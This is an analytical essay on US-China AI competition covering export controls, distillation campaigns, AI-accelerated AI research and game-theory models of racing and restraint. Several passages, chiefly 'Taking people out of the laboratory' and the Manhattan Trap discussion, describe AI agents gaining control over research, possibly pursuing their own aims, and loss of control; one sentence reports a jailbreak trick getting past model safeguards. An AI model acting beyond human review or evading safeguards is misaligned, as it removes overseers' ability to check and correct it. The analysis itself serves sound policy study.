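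The leaders have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The November rule has strained it. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the rule, which the ministry said departed from what the two leaders had agreed.

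China has also discouraged its own companies from buying American chips. In the summer of 2025, regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and urged companies to avoid the chip. Beijing slowed purchases of the H200 too, while officials debated whether it would deepen China's dependence, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum from May 2026. Chinese AI companies wanted the H200, especially for work that Chinese chips could not do well, but security officials would accept it only as a stopgap.

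Aidan Powers-Riggs, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, added in the same forum that buying H200s would tie China more closely to supply chains that run through Taiwan, the island Beijing wants to control. Beijing was holding up these purchases while Huawei made far too few chips to replace the lost computing power.

Washington also discourages purchases of Chinese AI products. In October 2026, it ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

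### Distillation and stolen weights

A laboratory without American chips can still benefit from them by distilling a model that an American company trained on them. In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during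 MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

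The case against DeepSeek is much weaker than the case against MiniMax and Moonshot. The agencies say the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both came out later. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude also seem too few to have been central to its work, though Anthropic could count only the traffic to its own model.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. As Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), it described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate when a company distils its own models, but objects to laboratories using false accounts to distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

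American companies have since made distillation harder, and the effects give some idea of how useful it was. Z.ai delayed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026. The Business Times reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot looked for other models to distil as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Moonshot probably wouldn't have done this if distillation helped only a little. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and Z.ai still managed to release GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model, in the same month.

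Stealing a model's weights would be more serious than distilling it. Distillation usually imitates only some of a model's abilities, but a thief who copies the weights has the model itself and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The agencies' September accusations concern distillation, not stolen weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have placed the weights of some models under export control, but the Bureau abolished that category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Export licences would not have stopped a thief anyway. Chip controls might limit the damage, because running many copies of a stolen model takes a lot of compute.

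### Do the controls buy time for safety?

Supporters argue that the controls give American laboratories time, some of which they could spend on making their models safe. There is now some evidence that the controls delay Chinese models. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and that the new rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. These forecasts date from a week after the rule took effect, so the delays could be shorter if the companies find other suppliers.

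It is much less clear that anyone will use the delay to work on safety. The controls do not require it. In its January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said their aim was to maintain American technological superiority, and the same rule allowed Nvidia to sell China chips that would shorten the delay. American laboratories also compete with each other, so even if Moonshot falls a year behind, Anthropic still has to worry about what OpenAI and Google will release next month.

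Critics argue that the controls speed up China's self-reliance. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 partly supports this view, since Washington had banned the H20 and then allowed it again within four months, giving China good reason not to depend on American supplies. But China was already trying to build its own chip industry before 2022, and Somala and Bye do not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. China's reluctance also suggests that lifting the controls now would not end its drive for self-reliance.

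The critics' claim that the controls encourage theft is clearly true of smuggling, because nobody would smuggle chips that were legal to import. The controls are less clearly to blame for distillation. A chip shortage makes it more attractive, but copying a competitor's answers saves money even for a company with plenty of chips. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that the controls help limit distillation, because doing it on a large scale requires advanced chips. That is true of training on the answers, but collecting them takes little more than accounts and money.

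Another objection to the controls is that they convince Beijing that any American safety proposal is an attempt at containment. The best available test is China's reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company gave only to selected users in spring 2026. Lee told DigiChina that Chinese officials at first regarded the warnings about Mythos as hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Their suspicion weakened later, when they began to worry that American companies could keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained exposed to them.

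Some cooperation has continued despite the controls. In September 2026, the same month the American agencies published their accusations, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a line of communication for serious AI incidents. This requires China to give up very little. Xi would find it harder to accept a proposal that both countries slow down, because it could preserve an American lead that Washington is using the chip controls to extend.

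## What happens to a lead when AI does the research?

A lead of a few months is worth more to a laboratory that can use its best model to build the next one faster. AI agents already do much of the engineering at the leading American laboratories, but experts disagree about where this will lead. In *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues write that some observers expect research to accelerate until people can hardly understand or control what it produces. Others regard AI as one more tool for writing software.

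### How the feedback loop works

Researchers use a new model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This lets them test more ideas each month and find more improvements, which they build into the next model. That model can do more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

Several things slow the cycle. Testing an idea takes compute, so a team with chips for ten experiments gains little from a machine that suggests a hundred. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. People also need time to read results, check a model for dangerous behaviour and approve the next step. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) shows that the gain depends on how much of the research AI does, how productive it is and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual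 pace, the project would go only ten times faster.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition for the cycle to keep accelerating once AI does all the research: each doubling of research effort must more than double software efficiency. Software efficiency is roughly the number of copies of an AI that a laboratory can run on the same chips, counting gains in ability as extra copies. If a laboratory doubles its research effort and its software becomes four times as efficient, it can run four times as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the next round goes faster. If the software becomes only 40% more efficient, the next round gets a smaller boost and progress slows.

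Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn this into a formula:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. The term p accounts for researchers getting in each other's way and for the compute that experiments need. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With the paper's central values, 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. Most of the extra speed in the model comes at the start, when full automation makes software progress about eight times faster.

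The value of r is very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They raise it to 4, because better training also makes models more capable and because developers keep improving models after the main training run. They then lower it to 1.2, because the laboratory in their model gets no new chips and gradually runs out of good ideas. Adjustments this large could easily have put the estimate below 1, and the paper's range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same threshold, but warns that this simple version treats intellectual work as the only source of progress.

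Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that full automation would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze more than ten years into that time. They present their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### What the loop does to a three-month lead

Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another and doubles its research speed, while its competitor's speed stays the same. Over the next six months, the leader makes what used to be a year's worth of progress and the follower makes six months' worth, so the lead grows to nine months at the old pace.

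If both laboratories double their speed at the same time, the gap stays at three months of progress at the old pace, but the follower can now cover it in six weeks. Each month of delay before the follower also doubles its speed adds a month to the gap, so a one-month delay widens it to four months. The gap then stays there unless the follower becomes the faster of the two.

The usual measurements would capture this poorly. Raschka's method measures how long ago the leaders had the follower's present score. It would put the follower that needs nine months to catch up only four and a half months behind, because the leader covered the distance at double speed. If both laboratories doubled their speed, the published lag would halve even though the difference in ability had not changed. A shrinking published lag between American and Chinese models could therefore mean that both countries are speeding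 up.

Full automation would have larger effects. If the leader made three years of progress in one year while the follower kept working at the old pace, a three-month lead would grow to 27 months by the end of that year. The lead would instead shrink to one month if the follower had automated as well.

### The evidence from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that the loop has started. Staff from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though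 a rate near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

Much of the public case comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. But METR gets a figure of 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

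If overall AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers' work must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), who is on METR's staff but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from training compute as well as software, so software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better software in turn comes from both experiments and researchers' labour. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, labour must have sped up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because the easy ideas are also running out faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

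METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more chips, and some of the progress then comes from the chips. Tadepalli borrows an equation in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone would make software progress 46% faster, and doubling both labour and compute would make it twice as fast.

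Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes the opposite, that growth in compute has not accelerated. He therefore takes the doubling as evidence against the view that a compute shortage would stop faster researchers from achieving much. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and that an intelligence explosion "could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its view, so outsiders can't easily determine how much of the credit belongs to AI.

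Anthropic meets its own threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

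A company about to sell shares gains from a reputation for rapid progress, but Anthropic had earlier been cautious in public. In August it said that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company called it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

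The speed-up may be smaller at other companies. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the documentation for Google's model Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. Google and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, so the comparison is rough.

### Where AI researchers still fail

AI is much less impressive at open-ended research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that agents cannot yet do this kind of AI research. In two trials, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the experts who had written the papers rejected the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about these trials, criticizes most tests of AI's research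 ability for using narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and a laboratory can speed up a great deal if people supply the ideas and machines do nearly everything else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes much the same division of labour, in which people at the company still set the goal but no longer have to supply the method. Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI can speed up a laboratory, but not yet the claim that it can replace the researchers.

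### What can rivals see?

Most of the acceleration is hard to see from outside. Anthropic's unreleased models contradict the argument that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could still make that argument. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even in public models.

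Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove information that could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions also make it harder for governments to judge how fast American research is going. The details that would help Beijing do so would often also help Chinese laboratories catch up. Washington doesn't automatically get them either, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

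METR's estimate for Anthropic is a poor guide to DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Engineers at the Chinese companies can use models about as good as the public American ones of three months earlier, so they can probably hand over much of the same work to AI. But they have far fewer chips, and automation makes that a bigger handicap. Suppose a Chinese laboratory had as many good researchers as an American one but a seventh of the compute, the ratio between the two countries. By the equation that Tadepalli uses, its software would improve about 42% as fast. If AI did all the research, the Chinese laboratory would also have a seventh of the labour, because AI runs on chips too, and its software would improve only a seventh as fast.

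That calculation leaves out copying. A follower can read the leader's papers, study its products and distil its models. Secrecy prevents some of this, because a follower cannot distil a model that has not been released. An American laboratory that kept its best models for its own research could therefore pull further ahead than the public record suggests, at least until someone stole the weights or a researcher took their knowledge to a rival.

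Secrecy also makes it hard to know how a rival became faster. A laboratory in Hangzhou can read that Anthropic has doubled its pace, but it cannot find out whether Anthropic bought more chips, wrote better tools or stopped checking its agents' work. If its managers wrongly assume that Anthropic stopped checking, they may cut their own checks in response.

### Taking people out of the laboratory

As AI speeds up research, skipping human review saves a larger share of the total time. Suppose a round of experiments takes nine days of work and one day of review. Skipping the review would save a tenth of the time, and few managers would think that worth the risk. If AI did the nine days' work in 0.9 days, the round would take 1.9 days, and review would account for more than half of it. Skipping the review would then make the laboratory about twice as fast.

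*When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that companies have major incentives to remove people from AI research, because the first to automate it could gain a decisive advantage. The forecasts of very rapid progress also depend on a company having done this. Davidson and Houlden assume that the laboratory never pauses for people to understand a development, check that the AI is safe or assess legal risks. Their 60% and 20% therefore apply to a laboratory that has already given up most of its oversight.

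Decisions could pass to machines without an order from Trump or Xi. A team first lets an agent choose how to run an experiment, then which experiment to run, and eventually which results are good enough to build on. Each step saves time, and none looks like a decision to hand over control of the laboratory. If the agent's judgement is subtly wrong, or it pursues its own aims, its choices can shape the next model before anyone has checked them.

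For now, laboratories have a selfish reason to keep their reviewers, because agents are still weak at choosing goals and would waste a great deal of compute if nobody checked their work. That reason will weaken as the agents improve. A laboratory would then keep its reviewers mainly for safety, and doing so would make it slower than a competitor without them.

### Does a faster laboratory make a stronger country?

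Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously. They doubt that AI's effects on society will arrive as quickly, because people and organisations change more slowly than models do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found faster ways to test drugs. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative without being beyond human control.

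This weakens the argument that either country could gain a decisive lead, one so large that the other could neither catch up nor resist. If hospitals, factories and ministries need years to make good use of a model, a nine-month lead may be over before it has changed much. The country that is better at adoption could gain more from a slightly older model, and China's AI Plus plan is roughly based on that idea. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and a leader gains less from a model that its rival can download.

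The argument is weaker where few people have to change how they work. GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox without any business having to reorganise first, and a laboratory can use a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training. The best models may not stay widely available either, since Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected users. A large lead in hacking or AI research could therefore matter within months, even if the wider economy took a decade to adjust.

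Many of the delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe occur while people decide something, such as whether a drug is safe or a system is ready to use. They want institutions to reform so that these decisions can be faster and still sound. A government that thought its lead would last nine months would have less patience. It could not change its factories or hospitals much in that time, but it could tell officials to approve things faster, or let software approve them.

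## Why would either government speed up if both fear the result?

A government may rush to build a technology it fears if it fears its rival more. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to make itself safer, its rival becomes less safe and responds, even if neither wants a war.

Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that the dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when a state can tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. States also cooperate more readily if being exploited would do them little harm and if each expects the other to cooperate.

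AI makes it hard to tell defence from attack. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the AI model Mythos helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Another model, GLM-5.3, used much the same skill to break into Firefox. If Beijing learns that an American agency has bought such a model, it cannot tell from the purchase alone whether the agency plans to defend or attack.

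### Races against a mistaken estimate

Fear can start a race even if the estimate behind it is wrong. In October 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Americans called their supposed shortfall the missile gap. The United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958 and built more as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had four.

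*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes Khrushchev's boast as a bluff that backfired. He had hoped that the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. The Americans kept building even after they learned the truth, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000 of these missiles. By then the programme presumably had budgets and supporters that no longer depended on the original estimate.

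The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was also partly a race against a competitor that was weaker than the project's scientists thought. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some of them worried until after the first test. They pressed on partly because they feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

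A country can also stay calm because it does not know how far ahead its rival is. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990. Its neighbours did not know how far behind they were, so they did not try to catch up.

Both kinds of mistake are possible with AI. Published estimates of China's lag already vary widely, and none of them covers unreleased models.

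### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

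A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much each side minds the other winning. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the follower lets the leader win, its average payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − d, which is then also its average payoff, since a safe win is worth 1. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

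s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore afford safety of at most d/e, or complete safety if d is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it can afford safety of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows safety of 0.5. To reach that level at full enmity, the leader would need a lead of 0.5. (These units do not translate into months. A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.)

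More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The paper's formulas give a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five if enmity is 1, everyone knows everyone's capability, and capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the gain from dropping all precautions. The risk rises because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams alone. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

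The paper also finds that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk. In the same example with two teams, the chance of disaster is 42% if they know each other's capabilities and 33% if each knows only its own. The chance is zero if neither team knows even its own capabilities, because a team that might already be ahead has less reason to take risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues later added luck to the model, so that the team with the best score does not always win. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage nearly settles it. Learning about a rival makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut corners if they turn out to be close. Corner-cutting is the larger effect only in very decisive races. Openness would therefore be dangerous if a few months' lead settled everything, but would mostly help in the slower world that Kapoor and colleagues expect.

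Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous if safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Each side then gains less from its own caution, because the other side can still cause a disaster. AI probably fits this case, since a Chinese laboratory that came second would still release its model.

### When is holding back the better choice?

In these models everyone develops the technology, and the only choice is how carefully. A game in which each government can either race or hold back shows when one would prefer to hold back. Suppose, for illustration, that leading alone is worth 10 to a government, joint restraint 6 and coming second 0, and that a disaster lowers each government's payoff by 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is a chance q of disaster.

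If only one government races, it expects an average payoff of 10 − 20q, and the other expects −10q. If both race, each expects 5 − 15q.

| Average payoff to one government | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| It holds back, its rival races | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Both race | 3.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

In every column, both governments do better if both show restraint than if both race. But if q is below 0.2, each does better by racing whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the name applies only under that second condition, when racing is the best choice regardless of what the other side does, though people often use it for the AI race in general.

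When q is above 0.2, a government does best to hold back if it is sure its rival will. If the rival races, racing is still the best reply, because a government that holds back alone faces the same danger and gives up its chance of winning. The choice therefore depends on how much each government trusts the other. At q = 0.3, holding back leaves a government 2 points better off than racing if the rival also holds back, and 3.5 points worse off if the rival races. It must therefore be about 64% sure that the rival will hold back (3.5 divided by 5.5). At q = 0.5, about 29% is enough.

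Fear of the technology therefore makes restraint easier, but only if both sides share it. If Washington puts q at 0.3 and Beijing puts it at 0.1, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington will race too if it understands this. Chinese officials who took the warnings about Mythos for hype or a pretext held a belief that could produce this result.

The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 30% to more than about 53%, a government would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing.

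Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give a more general condition. Two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Here A is the value of coming first, B is the value of coming second, and x is the chance that a careful country still beats one that accelerates. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while the other does not. On the right, c is the harm that both suffer if either accelerates. If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 10%, c must exceed 4 before restraint becomes stable.

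Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one builds AGI. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. A leader who expects AGI next year has less to gain from a reputation for keeping promises. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could also create conditions for cooperation.

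### What the models of 2026 add

The newer models differ mainly in how leaders weigh a disaster against defeat. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows progress, both countries cut it to the minimum. The formula has no term for a disaster, so neither country slows down to avoid one. The paper's reason is that defeat by a rival looks immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. This is a plausible account of how politicians think, and if it is right, warnings about superintelligence will influence them less than the other models suggest.

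Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race in which a disaster can be worse than defeat, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with a fairly clear path to superintelligence both race if the catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. Between these thresholds, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

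However, a state that "pauses" in this model still has about an 18% chance of reaching superintelligence first against an equal that races. The pause is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium, which makes a one-sided pause look more attractive than it probably would be.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing expert statements, polls and new government safety institutes. Some of this evidence is out of date, including Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on returning to office.

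*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time and react to each other, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the companies risk a disaster that would end both their profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. Lasting joint restraint is unstable if the risk is low, and unconditional racing is unstable if it is high. In between, both are possible, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China.

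In this model, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but a race is still possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company whose progress becomes visible only when it deploys an AI system can cheat for longer before its competitor reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot change it. Knowing that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can also use information to catch a cheat and respond, so each has less to gain from cheating.

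A race to automate decisions would have a long delay of this kind. A government can hide the removal of an approval step much more easily than a large data centre, and its rival might not find out until a crisis, when neither side would have time to restore the other's trust.

### Is a clear lead safer than a tie?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power's deterrent, and that governments understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project succeeded. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

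An AI system that could defeat every army would also be ruinous if its makers lost control of it. To gain such an advantage, it would probably have to improve so fast that its makers had little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of their own country, which in the United States could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

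Katzke and Futerman argue that secrecy doesn't easily solve the problem, because a rival keeps pace if its spies can get into the project and has more reason to attack if they can't.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would hold back if it believed the other would. They give joint restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and holding back alone 0. (Their table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these values, holding back is the better choice for a government that is more than about 11% sure its rival will do the same. The threshold is low because they rate winning the race far below joint restraint. A president who valued victory more would need to be much surer.

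Another of their examples shows how a government could recognize the danger and still race. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. If Washington cares only about its own survival, it will build. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

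The argument works best against a crash programme to build superintelligence. If AI brings advantages gradually, rivals can keep up, which removes both the case for such a programme and the trap. The two governments could still compete over exports, hacking and factory robots, which is closer to what their published plans describe.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues in its paper that a lead for democracies is safer than a tie. It wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, through tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation. It argues that a close race would put pressure on companies to release models without proper safety testing and make governments hesitate to regulate them. A large lead would leave time for precautions and give Washington more influence over Chinese practice. Anthropic also fears that powerful AI could let an authoritarian government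 repress people without the cooperation of large numbers of police and officials.

There is some evidence that it matters which country leads. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors behind, reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the US government's AI safety centre used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But these figures concern misuse, and are little help in judging whether an American superintelligence would be easier to control than a Chinese one.

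Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports Anthropic's argument, since a team with a longer lead can take more precautions. But in the model, the lead is over the next-best team. If that team is also American, the two would have to agree on precautions, or Washington would have to restrain them both.

How a country gets its lead also matters. Suppose export controls lengthen the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The level of safety the leader can maintain then falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. Nobody can measure enmity this precisely, but the trade-off is real, and anyone arguing for the controls has to weigh the hostility they cause against the months they gain.

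A country that has fallen far behind may also become more reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work, a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar case, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Fudenberg and Koh describe a cooperative outcome in which the leading company eventually lets the other catch up, because the follower will not slow down while it is behind. Washington would find it very hard to let China catch up in this way.

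The largest problem with seeking a lead is that Beijing can reason the same way. A Chinese official who believes a close race is dangerous and an American victory intolerable has good reason to want China 12 months ahead. Only one country can lead, and each one's attempt to do so makes the race closer and more hostile for the other.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since put more weight on slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 he called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established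 companies from competition.

A country that is ahead can slow down to work on safety, but a 12-month lead allows at most 12 months of delay before its rival catches up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic accepts that a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries to take part.

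In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become more resilient and better able to counter an enemy's AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Their aim is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes. In the worked game, this would raise the payoff for coming second. If that payoff were 4 instead of 0, a government would need to be only about 51% sure of its rival's restraint to hold back itself at q = 0.3, rather than 64%. The United States could also become more resilient without Beijing's consent. But Beijing could see some of the measures as offensive, especially those for countering Chinese forces.

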